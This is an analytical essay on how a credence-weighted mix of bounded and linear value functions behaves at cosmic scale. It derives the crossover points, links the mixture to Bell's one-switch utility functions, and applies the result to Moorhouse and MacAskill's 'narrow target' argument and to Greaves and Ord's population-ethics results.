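# Mixing Bounded and Linear Views of Value: Why the Linear Part Takes Over at Cosmic Scale

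## What bounded and linear views of value say

Axiology is the branch of moral philosophy that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Suppose a good society already exists around one star. How much better does the world become when people build an equally good society around a second star, or around a billionth? Some philosophers hold the linear view that each addition counts for as much as the one before. Others hold the bounded view that additions count for less and less, so that total goodness levels off at a ceiling. This disagreement rarely affects ordinary choices, but it matters a great deal in the ethics of the long-term future, where writers compare civilisations that differ in size by twenty orders of magnitude or more. Someone who has thought about both views may well be unsure which is right.

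### Value functions

A value function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For questions of scale, it helps to write this number as a function of R, the resources (matter, energy, space and time) that a civilisation uses, assuming it uses them as well as it can. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough for these questions, because it doesn't show whether the best future is slightly better than the second best or a million times better. To measure how much better one outcome is than another, philosophers usually look at gambles.

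John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the method in 1944 for a person's preferences, and *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) applies it to betterness. The paper considers moral views that rank prospects, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and that satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that of any two prospects, one is better or the two are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in goodness, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, doesn't change their order. If a ranking satisfies all four, there is a value function for which the better prospect always has the higher expected value.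 A prospect's expected value is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The axioms don't fix the zero point or the size of the unit. If v represents a view, so does av + b for any positive a and any b. For example, if a view gives extinction a value of 0, some middling future 0.8 and the best future 1, then multiplying by 180 and adding 32 turns these values into 32, 176 and 212. The same calculation converts a temperature to degrees Fahrenheit from a scale on which water freezes at 0 and boils at 1. The middling future is still four-fifths of the way from extinction to the best future, and the ranking of gambles doesn't change. Nothing in the view makes the middling future 5.5 times as good as extinction, even though 176 is 5.5 times 32. For the same reason, a 0.8 on one theory can't be compared with a 0.8 on another until both theories share a common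 scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill fix the two free choices by convention. They assign 0 to near-term extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of any other future is then a probability. If a future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3.

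Not every moral view fits the axioms. Someone who thinks that some outcomes are incomparable rejects completeness, and someone who denies that impartial goodness exists has no ranking to represent. Non-consequentialist views can fit, though, because a person may rank one outcome above another and still think it wrong to bring about the better one. The method also builds attitudes to risk into the meaning of value. A philosopher who separates how good an outcome is from how much a small chance of it should count will want two scales, but the axioms provide only one.

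### The linear view

On a linear view, the best achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used: L(R) = cR, where c is a positive constant. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. In *Population axiology*, Greaves writes its value function as the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average well-being. Two similar star systems can support twice as many lives as one at the same level of well-being, so the total doubles. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the proportion is only approximate, because a larger civilisation might gain from specialisation and trade, or lose for other reasons. They expect these effects to even out at large scales, where the universe is roughly the same everywhere.

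The main reason for holding a linear view is separability, the idea that each region contributes its own amount to the value of the whole, whatever exists elsewhere. The value of two regions is then the sum of their separate values. If the regions are also alike, total value is proportional to their number, so a million regions are worth a million times as much as one.

Giving up separability has odd results. In the best-known example, called the Egyptology objection, a couple wondering whether it would be good to have a child would have to find out how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their mean well-being, has this result because whether a new life raises or lowers the mean depends on the well-being of everyone who has ever lived. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* makes the general point that, on a non-separable theory, which of two additions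 to a population is better can depend on facts about the people already there. For a civilisation spread over many galaxies, those people may be billions of light years away and forever out of contact.

Separability also has a large practical consequence. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that theories on which a world's value is a sum of separate contributions generally give great importance to big changes in population size, and so tend to favour humanity's long-term survival over the interests of the present generation. Theories without that structure do not necessarily have these implications.

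### The size of the reachable universe

On a linear view, the stakes depend on how much a civilisation could use. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even a traveller at the speed of light can reach only some of what astronomers see. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) computes the limit by adding up the distance light can cover from today onward, with each stretch scaled to present-day distances. The total is about 16.6 billion light years. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region inside that radius the affectable universe.

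Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe, and MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collected edition of the series that includes their essay, gives 10^22 stars. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) gives a lower figure of about 2 × 10^21 stars that our radio signals will ever pass. It also puts the Milky Way at about 200 billion stars, and 20 billion galaxies of that size would hold 4 × 10^21. So 10^22 is probably high, but a factor of five hardly matters for arguments where the relevant ratios are many powers of ten.

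On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, provided that the other galaxies would not otherwise be used for very good ends.

### The bounded view

Many people find that hard to accept, and gambles show why. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The society stays within our solar system. The choice is between a guarantee of this future and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future (one worth at least 0.9) and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

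If common-sense utopia uses one star system out of 10^22, its linear value is at most about 10^−22. The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 × 10^−6, which is ninety million billion times as much. The gamble would still be ahead if its chance of success were cut to one in 10^21. Someone who holds the linear view may refuse the gamble, perhaps because she thinks it is wrong to run such risks with other people's lives. But she must still say that it is the better prospect, a verdict many people find fanatical.

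A bounded view avoids it. On a bounded view, the goodness of an outcome cannot exceed some fixed ceiling. A convenient example, chosen here for its simple arithmetic, is

B(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k),

where e is about 2.718 and k is the saturation scale, the amount of resources over which the view gains most of its value. The ceiling of 1 is a choice of unit. In this example it applies to what a civilisation starting from Earth adds to the world, and suffering is left out of account.

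| Resources used | Value, as a share of the ceiling | Worth of a little more, compared with the very first resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1k | 9.5% | 90% |
| k | 63.2% | 37% |
| 2k | 86.5% | 14% |
| 5k | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 10k | 99.995% | 0.005% |

While R is small compared with k, the curve is almost a straight line, and a person with this view reasons about small projects much as a total utilitarian would. Once R reaches a few multiples of k, more resources add almost no value. If k equals the resources of common-sense utopia, a guarantee of that future is worth 0.632 and the 0.001% gamble is worth at most 0.00001, so the guarantee is worth about 63,000 times as much.

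Philosophers have also proposed bounded views for reasons other than gambling. Greaves describes "variable value" theories, which multiply average well-being by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly toward a limit. If there is also a cap on how well a single life can go, total value is bounded. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft theory from April 2026, value is bounded because there are only so many different kinds of experience to realise.

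Bounded views have a drawback too, because they recommend extreme caution. Suppose a civilisation already uses 20k. Its value is within about two billionths of the ceiling, so no expansion, however vast, can add more than that. On the bounded view, it should turn down the entire affectable universe if the attempt carries a three-in-a-billion risk of losing everything. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of risky prospects either recommends trading a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous, as linear views do, or permits forgoing any gain, however large, to avoid a minute increase in risk, as bounded views do, or else breaks transitivity. So the argument from gambles identifies a real problem for the linear view but doesn't show that the bounded view's problem is less serious.

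Bounded views also violate separability. With the formula above, the first k of resources adds 0.632 to the value of the world and an identical second k adds only 0.233. With some other bounded curves, existing resources can even reverse the ranking of local options. If value equals R/(R + k) and nothing else exists, a sure addition of k is better than a 50% chance of adding 3k, at 0.5 against 0.375. If 10k already exist in distant galaxies, the gamble is slightly better, at 0.9188 against 0.9167. The exponential formula avoids this reversal because existing resources shrink all further gains and losses by the same factor, but the gains still shrink relative to anything a person weighs outside the formula.

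### Mostly-great futures and the narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* when it is worth more than half as much as the best feasible one, with extinction at zero. Such a future is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They attach no special importance to the halfway mark, and count a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 as equal in value to a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. They ask how easily a civilisation would end up above that mark, considering the ways the future might go if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. If mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions, with less than a 1% chance, say, they are a *narrow target*. Civilisation might still reach a narrow target, but only through deliberate effort.

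On the linear view, the target is narrow because a civilisation has to use most of the reachable resources and use them in close to the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best uses of matter and energy are far better than nearly all others, just as the largest fortunes and the most-cited papers far exceed typical ones. The direct evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is far from measuring what a galaxy could support.

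On the bounded view, a civilisation can make up for using resources poorly by using more of them. With the exponential formula, it reaches half the maximum value with resources of about 0.7k. If it uses them only 1% as well as it could, it needs about 70k, which is a tiny fraction of what it can reach if k is the size of a star system or even a galaxy. On the linear view, the same civilisation achieves only 0.01 of the maximum value even if it uses the whole affectable universe.

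### Uncertainty between theories

Like most theories in ethics, each view has a serious argument for it and an uncomfortable consequence. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that a thoughtful person should divide her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) among several theories. They point to the difficulty of the subject, to disagreement among equally well-informed people, and to evidence of overconfidence, since people who claim to be 98% certain of something turn out to be wrong about 30% of the time.

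Their proposal for acting under such uncertainty starts from uncertainty about facts. In a case they take from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. Drug A completely cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either condition. If a full cure scores 100, a near-cure 90 and death 0, drugs A and C each have an expected score of 50, and drug B has an expected score of 90. She should prescribe drug B, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would do better.

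MacAskill and colleagues treat moral theories like the two diagnoses. For each option, multiply its value according to each theory by the credence in that theory, add the products, and choose the option with the highest sum. With theories T1, T2 and so on, the expected value of an option A is

credence in T1 × value of A on T1 + credence in T2 × value of A on T2 + …

They recommend the rule when the units of different theories are comparable and the theories supply ratios of differences in value, as those with von Neumann-Morgenstern value functions do. Some philosophers reject adding values across theories altogether.

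On a bounded view with k the size of one star system, a civilisation that uses ten star systems well has achieved 99.995% of the possible value, and the remaining 10^22 or so systems can add almost nothing. On the linear view, those remaining systems hold practically all the possible value. The problem of scale is what a person who gives some credence to each view has reason to want when so many systems are at stake.

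## Adding the two views and finding the crossover

Someone who is fairly sure that value has a ceiling might still give the linear view a credence of 1%. Under the rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend, she adds the two views, each weighted by her credence in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill average three views this way in a short numerical example, but they don't trace how the average changes as resources grow. The algebra is short, so we can work through it in full here, using the exponential bounded view from before.

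### The formula

We can count resources in multiples of the saturation scale, so that R = 1 now means an amount k. Value under the bounded view is then 1 − e^(−R). The slope of a value curve is the value added per unit of resources by a small increase, and this curve's slope at R = 0 is 1.

The linear view becomes λR. Here λ is the exchange rate, the value of the first unit of resources on the linear view divided by its value on the bounded view. Setting λ = 1 assumes small-scale agreement, which means that both views value the first small amounts equally. Other ways of putting two theories on one scale can give a λ far from 1, so the formulas keep it as a separate letter. With credence p in the linear view, the mixture is

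M(R) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−R)) + pλR,

and its slope is

M′(R) = (1 − p)e^(−R) + pλ.

The first part of the slope shrinks as R grows, and the second part stays constant. The slope therefore keeps falling, so M is concave everywhere and each addition is worth a little less than the one before. But the slope never falls below pλ, whereas on the bounded view alone it would go to zero. M has diminishing returns at every scale yet never levels off, and someone who looked only at its downward bend could easily mistake it for a bounded curve.

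Multiplying out the brackets shows what M looks like far from the start:

M(R) = (1 − p) + pλR − (1 − p)e^(−R).

The last term quickly shrinks toward zero, leaving a straight line. With p = 1% and λ = 1, the gap between the curve and the line is less than 0.00005 at R = 10. Beyond about ten saturation scales, a person with this mixture ranks futures almost exactly as a total utilitarian would if every future came with a fixed bonus of 0.99.

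### The two crossovers

At what point does the linear part take over? There are two reasonable answers, and they can be far apart.

The marginal crossover is the resource level beyond which one more unit adds more to the mixture through the linear view than through the bounded view. It lies where the two parts of the slope are equal, (1 − p)e^(−R) = pλ, which gives

R = ln((1 − p)/(pλ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 1% and λ = 1 this is ln 99, or about 4.6.

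The total crossover is the level of R above which the linear view contributes more than half of the mixture's total value. It occurs where (1 − p)(1 − e^(−R)) = pλR. This equation has no equally simple solution, but when pλ is small, the bounded part is almost at its ceiling long before the linear part equals it, so the crossover is very close to R = (1 − p)/(pλ). In the same example, that is 99.

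| Resources used (in multiples of k) | Value from the bounded part | Value from the linear part | Linear share of the total | Linear share of the next unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.626 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 4.6 | 0.980 | 0.046 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 9% | 99.6% |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 10 | 91% | almost 100% |

If k is the size of one star system, then from the fifth system onwards most of the value of further expansion comes from the linear view, in which this person has only 1% credence. Between the fifth system and the ninety-ninth, most of the value already achieved still comes from the bounded view, so she has a lot to lose according to that view and little to gain except according to the linear one.

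The approximation for the total crossover is inaccurate when the two parts start out nearly even. At p = 40% and λ = 1, it gives 1.5, while the true figure is 0.87. If pλ is larger than 1 − p, the linear part is larger from the first unit, so there is no crossover.

Both crossovers depend on p and λ only through the ratio pλ/(1 − p). A person with 1% credence and λ = 1 therefore has the same crossovers as a person with 0.1% credence and a λ of about 10. They also rank gambles the same way, because their value functions differ only in scale. Nobody could tell from their choices among such futures which of them had the higher credence in the linear view.

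### A bounded view that levels off more slowly

The exponential curve approaches its ceiling unusually fast. The curve R/(1 + R) also starts with slope 1 and has a ceiling of 1, but it rises more slowly. At R = 10 it reaches only 91% of the ceiling, while the exponential reaches 99.995%. The slope of R/(1 + R) is 1/(1 + R)², so the marginal crossover, where (1 − p)/(1 + R)² equals pλ, is at R = √((1 − p)/(pλ)) − 1. The total crossover is at exactly R = (1 − p)/(pλ) − 1.

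| Credence in the linear view (λ = 1) | Marginal crossover, exponential | Marginal crossover, R/(1 + R) | Total crossover, exponential | Total crossover, R/(1 + R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 9 | 8 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 8.9 | 99 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 30.6 | 999 | 998 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 999 | about a million | about a million |
| one in a trillion | 27.6 | about a million | about a trillion | about a trillion |

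The shape of the bounded curve hardly affects the total crossover. The bounded part can contribute at most 1 − p, so the linear part is ahead once pλR exceeds that amount. This holds even if the bounded view isn't concave.

The marginal crossover depends on the shape of the bounded curve. With the exponential curve, a tenfold cut in credence in the linear view moves the crossover out by only 2.3 saturation scales. With R/(1 + R), the same cut roughly triples the crossover scale once p is small. If a bounded curve rose in steps, with a small jump each time civilisation reached some new size, the view that adds more value at the margin could change many times. The figure of 4.6 is therefore specific to the exponential curve, while the figure of 99 is approximately right for any bounded view that has almost reached its ceiling by then.

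### Bell's one-switch theorem

Decision theorists knew the curve M long before anyone applied it to galaxies. In *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk*, Bell (1988) asked how a person's choice between two gambles should change as the person gets richer. He suggested that it may seem reasonable for the preference either to stay the same at every level of wealth or to switch once, at a single critical level. A utility function (a value function for one person's preferences) satisfies the one-switch rule if this holds for every pair of gambles.

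*When Ross meets Bell* (Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2011) explains the reasoning behind the rule. Suppose gamble X has the higher average payoff but also the worst possible outcome. A poor and cautious person picks the safer gamble, Y. As she grows richer, the worst outcome matters less to her. Eventually she switches to X for its higher average payoff, and after that more money gives her no reason to switch back.

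Bell proved that only a small class of functions meets this condition, though it sounds weak. Becoming less risk-averse with wealth isn't enough. Li (2022), in *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications*, gives an example with two gambles. Gamble A pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and $1,000 otherwise. Gamble B pays $3,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. A person with logarithmic utility, whose risk aversion falls steadily with wealth, prefers A at a wealth of $2,500, B at $5,000 and A again at $10,000. With a linear-plus-exponential function that Li borrows from a textbook, the person prefers B at $2,500 and A at $5,000 and above.

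The four families in Bell's class are quadratic functions, sums of two exponentials, linear times exponential, and linear plus exponential. Denuit and colleagues write the last as lx − c·exp(−γx), where x is wealth and the other letters are positive constants. M has this form, with l = pλ, c = 1 − p and γ = 1, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

It is easy to check that M satisfies the rule. Suppose a civilisation already uses resources w, and compare two uncertain additions X and Y. The expected value of X minus that of Y is

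(1 − p)e^(−w) × (average of e^(−Y) − average of e^(−X)) + pλ × (average of X − average of Y).

Only e^(−w) changes as w grows, and it shrinks steadily towards zero. A constant plus a steadily shrinking term can change sign at most once. Bell proved the harder result, that no other families qualify.

Suppose one option adds a single saturation scale for certain, and another has a 10% chance of adding twenty and otherwise adds nothing. On the bounded view, the sure addition is about six times as good as the gamble. On the linear view, the gamble is twice as good as the sure addition. Neither comparison depends on how much already exists. On the mixture with p = 1% and λ = 1, however, the sure addition is better when w is below about 4.0, and the gamble is better above that. The mixture therefore makes the ranking depend on what exists elsewhere, which is a version of the problem that defenders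 of separability raise against average utilitarianism. This dependence fades at large scales, where the mixture is nearly linear.

Bell's theorem also gives the marginal crossover a second meaning: it is where M's local risk aversion is half that of the exponential bounded view. Economists measure local risk aversion by dividing the rate at which a utility function's slope falls by the slope itself. For the exponential bounded view, this measure is 1 at every scale. For M, it equals the bounded part's share of the slope, which starts at 0.99 in the example, is exactly one half at the marginal crossover, and falls to about 0.0045 by R = 10.

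The one-switch rule does not require a linear part, even when combined with risk aversion at all levels of wealth and risk aversion that falls as wealth rises. The bounded function 1 − ½e^(−R) − ½e^(−2R) meets all three conditions. It is an even mixture of two bounded views with different saturation scales. Denuit and colleagues give the two conditions on risk aversion as examples of reasonable requirements that, they say, leave linear-plus-exponential as the only relevant family when added to the one-switch rule. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) has a broader version of the theorem, in which the one-switch rule and falling risk aversion together lead to sums of exponentials. Linear-plus-exponential is the limiting case in which one exponential becomes so gradual that it is a straight line.

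Singling out the linear part requires a further condition, such as that risk aversion falls all the way to zero. In the bounded counterexample, it falls only from about 1.67 to 1. Bell and Fishburn later found a stricter condition, in *Strong One-Switch Utility* (2001), that characterises the linear-plus-exponential family. Denuit and colleagues reach the same family from a stronger definition of risk aversion that the economist Stephen Ross proposed in 1981. These results concern how a person might sensibly feel about money. Someone who believes that value has a ceiling will not accept that her aversion to risking a good world should vanish as the world grows, and the theorem gives her no reason to. However, it does show that a person's attitudes to risk alone can lead her to the shape of M, without any uncertainty between moral theories.

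### From the crossover to the narrow target

Suppose now that a future fully satisfies the bounded view and leaves everything else in the universe unused. How much of the achievable value has it got? Write N for the reachable resources, counted in saturation scales. The future's own value is about 1 − p, and the most that anyone could achieve is (1 − p) + pλN, so its share is

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + pλN).

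If k is one star system, N is about 10^22. With p = 1% and λ = 1, the share is 0.99 divided by slightly more than 10^20, or about 10^−20. The formula leaves out the small linear value of the resources that the future does use. For a civilisation of ten star systems, including it raises the share by only about a tenth.

The same ten systems would score 99.995% on the bounded view alone and 10^−21 on the linear view alone. Giving the bounded view 99% credence raises the score only from 10^−21 to about 1.1 × 10^−20.

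A mostly-great future needs more than half of the maximum possible value. On the mixture with p = 1%, a civilisation reaches this only if it uses at least N/2 − 49.5 saturation scales of resources in the best way. On the linear view alone, the requirement would be N/2. The weight this person gives to the bounded view therefore lowers the requirement by only about fifty star systems out of five thousand billion billion.

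The share of the satisfied-but-small future exceeds one half only if pλN is below 1 − p, which means that the reachable resources fall short of the total crossover. With λ = 1 and N = 10^22, that requires a credence in the linear view below about one in 10^22. If k is a whole galaxy, N drops to about 20 billion and the threshold rises to one in 20 billion. At a credence of 1%, fewer than 99 saturation scales must be within reach, which is less absurd than it sounds because nobody knows k with any precision. Giving the linear view a credence of exactly zero also prevents the linear part from taking over.

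This condition is easy to overlook because people often conflate three claims about M. The first is that M is unbounded, and the second is that the linear part's share of the total approaches 100% as resources grow without limit. Both are true for any p and λ above zero. The third is that the linear part dominates within reachable resources. The narrow target depends on this third claim, which doesn't follow from the first two.

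If p = 10^−30, λ = 1 and N = 10^22, M still has no ceiling and still becomes linear in the limit, but this hardly matters in practice because the entire reachable universe adds only 10^−8 through the linear part. A civilisation that satisfied the bounded view and stopped would have 99.999999% of the value it could achieve. The marginal crossover is a poor guide to this, since it comes at about 69 star systems. Beyond that point, the linear view supplies most of the value of each further system, but all those systems together add almost no value.

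The result also depends on what counts as achievable. Moorhouse and MacAskill's benchmark is a future at the 99.99th percentile, while N is everything that a civilisation could ever use. A reader of their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, asked whether most of the value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures, beyond the benchmark, and on the mixture it could. If a future at the 99.99th percentile uses only a thousandth of the reachable resources, the small future's share rises from 10^−20 to 10^−17, which is still negligible. But if the chance that anyone ever leaves the solar system is below one in 10,000, the benchmark future is confined to the solar system, and common-sense utopia might count as mostly great on the linear view too.

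Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, write that if civilisation survives, widespread settlement of other star systems looks feasible and even probable. This is a problem for any argument from scale alone, because if most surviving civilisations would spread through the reachable universe anyway, requiring them to use most of the universe's resources rules out few of the likely futures. Small futures would still have low value, but they would be rare. The case for a narrow target would then have to rest mostly on how civilisations use the resources they take.

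### How well the resources are used

Suppose a civilisation uses a fraction f of the reachable resources and gets, on average, a fraction q of the best possible value from each unit. Once pλN is large, its share of achievable value on the mixture is very nearly f × q. A civilisation that settles 90% of what it can reach must therefore get, on average, at least 56% of the best possible value from each unit it uses to count as mostly great.

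On the bounded part alone, a civilisation can make up for using its resources poorly by being large or by having a few successes. Ten superb star systems among 10^22 mediocre ones are enough. On the linear part, neither works, because the civilisation has no other universe to expand into and ten superb systems add only ten systems' worth of value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that q will be low unless people aim for the best. They assume separability, which implies that some arrangement of matter and energy yields the most value per unit of resources, and that the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. They do not claim to know what this arrangement is. It might be the size of a planet and last an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They also argue that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in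 which a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others.

An example shows how much the tail matters. Suppose a civilisation spreads its resources over many uses without regard to which is best, and the standard of excellence is a use that only one in 10,000 would beat. If value per unit varied the way adult heights do, with an average of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, the average use would reach 87% of the standard. If instead the chance of a use being worth more than x fell as 1/x², starting from a minimum of 1, the average use would be worth 2 and the standard 100, so the civilisation would reach 2% of the standard.

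Moorhouse and MacAskill give several kinds of evidence that value resembles the second case: the sizes of cities, the popularity of creative works, the value for money of consumer goods and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries. They also quote people on their best moments. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of what he felt around his epileptic seizures was worth ten years of life. Taken literally, that is a ratio of about a hundred million to one. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade.

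None of this comes close to measuring how much value a galaxy could hold. Cities and bestsellers become so unequal partly because success attracts more success, and there is no obvious reason for the value of experiences to grow that way. The health programmes are a closer comparison because they are measured by good done per unit of cost, but part of their spread comes from neglect that a rich civilisation would have ended. A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition adds that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially no value. That is surely right, but people don't choose uses at random, so the relevant distribution covers what civilisations are likely to do. Most of what people do with resources serves somebody's happiness or purposes.

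The same footnote gives a more theoretical reason. If value per unit is the product of performance along many dimensions, a few uses will be far more valuable than the rest. In a similar model for the future as a whole, Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. Using their formal benchmark, the 99.99th percentile, we can calculate that about 0.6% of futures in this model are mostly great, slightly below the 1% that they suggest as a mark of a narrow target.

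But the figure depends heavily on the set-up. About 16% of futures are mostly great if there are two factors instead of five, and about 13% are if there are five factors that always rise and fall together. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested that greater wealth, clearer thinking and better bargaining might lead people to get things right systematically, so success on one factor would be a good sign of success on the others. MacAskill accepted that someone might improve all the factors in a correlated way. The narrow-target claim sets aside any extra effort to bring about what is best, but growing wealth and knowledge could link the factors even without that effort.

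Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if a person is merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, her expected distribution, averaged over the possibilities, is fat-tailed too. They think this makes the case fairly robust. The mathematics is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they need. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. On one, every likely use of a galaxy is worth 1. On the other, 99% of uses are worth 1 and the remaining 1% are worth 1,000. In the averaged distribution, 0.5% of uses are worth 1,000, and by that standard almost every future is a failure.

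But if the first hypothesis is true, nothing worth 1,000 was available, and every civilisation that fills its galaxies has a near-best future. Her chance of a mostly-great future is then about one half, far above 1%. MacAskill's edition defines the best feasible future by a probability distribution much better informed than ours, so we should settle doubts of this kind before fixing the benchmark. The averaging does show that almost all of the expected loss from careless use of resources comes from the possibility that the best uses are extraordinarily good.

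## The same result in population ethics

Population ethicists found this takeover in theories about populations before anyone described it for resources. Greaves and Ord give the fullest published treatment in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), where they form the same kind of mixture from theories about which populations are better. They call the resulting ranking a person's effective axiology, the ranking she should act on while she remains unsure which theory is right.

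Greaves and Ord examine three kinds of choice. In each, once enough people are at stake, an agent's effective axiology agrees with the total view, which is total utilitarianism's ranking of outcomes and the standard linear view. This holds however low her credence in the total view is, provided it isn't zero. They say that a theory overpowers its rivals when it settles a choice in this way despite low credence.

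### The theories in the mixture

In the table, n is the number of people who ever live and A is their average lifetime well-being. The last column shows the effect of adding one person with a good but below-average life to a very large population.

| Theory | Value of a population | Effect of the extra person |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | A × n | Better by that person's well-being |
| Average view | A | Worse, by an amount that shrinks to zero |
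| Variable value I | A × g(n), where g rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling | Shrinks to zero |
| Variable value II | f(A) × g(n), where f also rises ever more slowly | Shrinks to zero |
| Presentism | Total well-being of the people who already exist when the choice is made | None |
| Necessitarianism | Total well-being of the people who will exist whatever one chooses | None |

The philosopher Thomas Hurka described both variable-value views in 1983. Presentism and necessitarianism are meant to capture the idea that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Neither view has to put an upper limit on value. On presentism, value would rise without limit if people alive today could become happier without limit, but it doesn't depend on how many people are born later. So the total view can outweigh even an unbounded theory, as long as little is at stake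 on that theory in the choice at hand.

None of the six theories depends on how well-being is distributed, but Greaves and Ord's results also hold for versions that give extra weight to the worse off.

### Adding one person

Suppose n people exist with average well-being A, and a choice would add one more person, whose well-being b is positive but below A. On the total view, adding this person is worth b, whatever n is. On the average view, it is worth (b − A)/(n + 1), a loss that shrinks as the population grows. With A = 50 and b = 10, the loss is 8 points in a population of four and about six billionths of a point in a population of seven billion.

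Someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view might count one point of average well-being as equal to one point in a single life. Her effective axiology then favours the addition once more than 395 people already exist. If she counts a point of average well-being a million times as heavily, the threshold rises to about 396 million people. Any fixed exchange rate gives a finite threshold.

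Greaves and Ord point out that this reverses an intuition behind the variable-value views. Many people think that adding people with below-average welfare improves a small world and worsens a large one, and Hurka built his theories to follow the total view at small sizes and the average view at large ones. The mixture is instead more likely to match the average view when the population is small, and it matches the total view when the population is large.

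The result requires the exchange rate between the two views to stay fixed as the population grows, a substantial condition that Greaves and Ord state explicitly. Suppose the same person instead sets her scale so that one extra point for one existing person counts equally on both views. That benefit raises the average by 1/n, so she must scale up the average view in proportion to n. The addition is then worth 10 on the total view and about −40 on the average view at any large population size, and the total view prevails only if her credence in it exceeds 80%. MacAskill and colleagues note that putting the two views on one scale requires choosing a particular population size, and they see no non-arbitrary way to choose it.

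A theorem by Tarsney and Thomas makes the choice of scale more important. They show that when a choice leaves enough people unaffected, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view does. On a critical-level view, each extra life counts for its well-being minus a fixed amount, which here is the average well-being of the unaffected people. Tarsney and Thomas think that the real unaffected population, including past animals and perhaps distant aliens, is plausibly far larger than the whole population of our future light cone. If so, below-average lives count against an option on the average view almost in proportion to their number. At a fixed exchange rate, the total view still outweighs the average view, because any choice can change the average only minutely. If the scale changes with population size, the total view might not outweigh the average view even when whole planets are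 at stake.

### Extinction risk

In the second case, an action would slightly raise the well-being of the present generation but create a small chance that no later generation exists. On the total view, the expected loss is that chance multiplied by the total well-being of future people, which grows without limit as their number increases. On presentism and necessitarianism, the action is better, and its advantage is the gain to present people, which stays the same however many descendants they might have. Greaves and Ord assume that future people would be better off than present ones, so the action is also worse on the average view when the future is long enough.

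Their numerical example uses two theories, the total view and a person-affecting theory on which only present people count. They assume that a benefit to an existing person is worth the same on both theories, which is a kind of small-scale agreement. Humanity's expected remaining lifespan is a million years, and each century brings seven billion new people, who each live for 100 years. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000.

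The arithmetic is right. A million years is 10,000 generations, or 70 trillion people, so a one-in-100,000 chance of saving them is worth 700 million lives in expectation. The sacrifice is as bad as losing 7 million lives. Safety is therefore better by 693 million lives on the total view, which is 99 times the 7 million lives by which it is worse on the person-affecting theory.

Someone with credence in only these two theories should therefore choose safety if her credence in the total view is above 1%. Greaves and Ord say elsewhere in the paper that an honest enquirer's credence in total and critical-level views should probably be no lower than about 1%. A person with 1% credence in the total view and the rest in the person-affecting theory would be indifferent. So in this example, overpowering begins at about the lowest credence they consider reasonable.

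The seven billion cancels out, because it appears in both the present and future populations. The ratio is

(future generations × cut in risk ÷ share of well-being given up) − 1.

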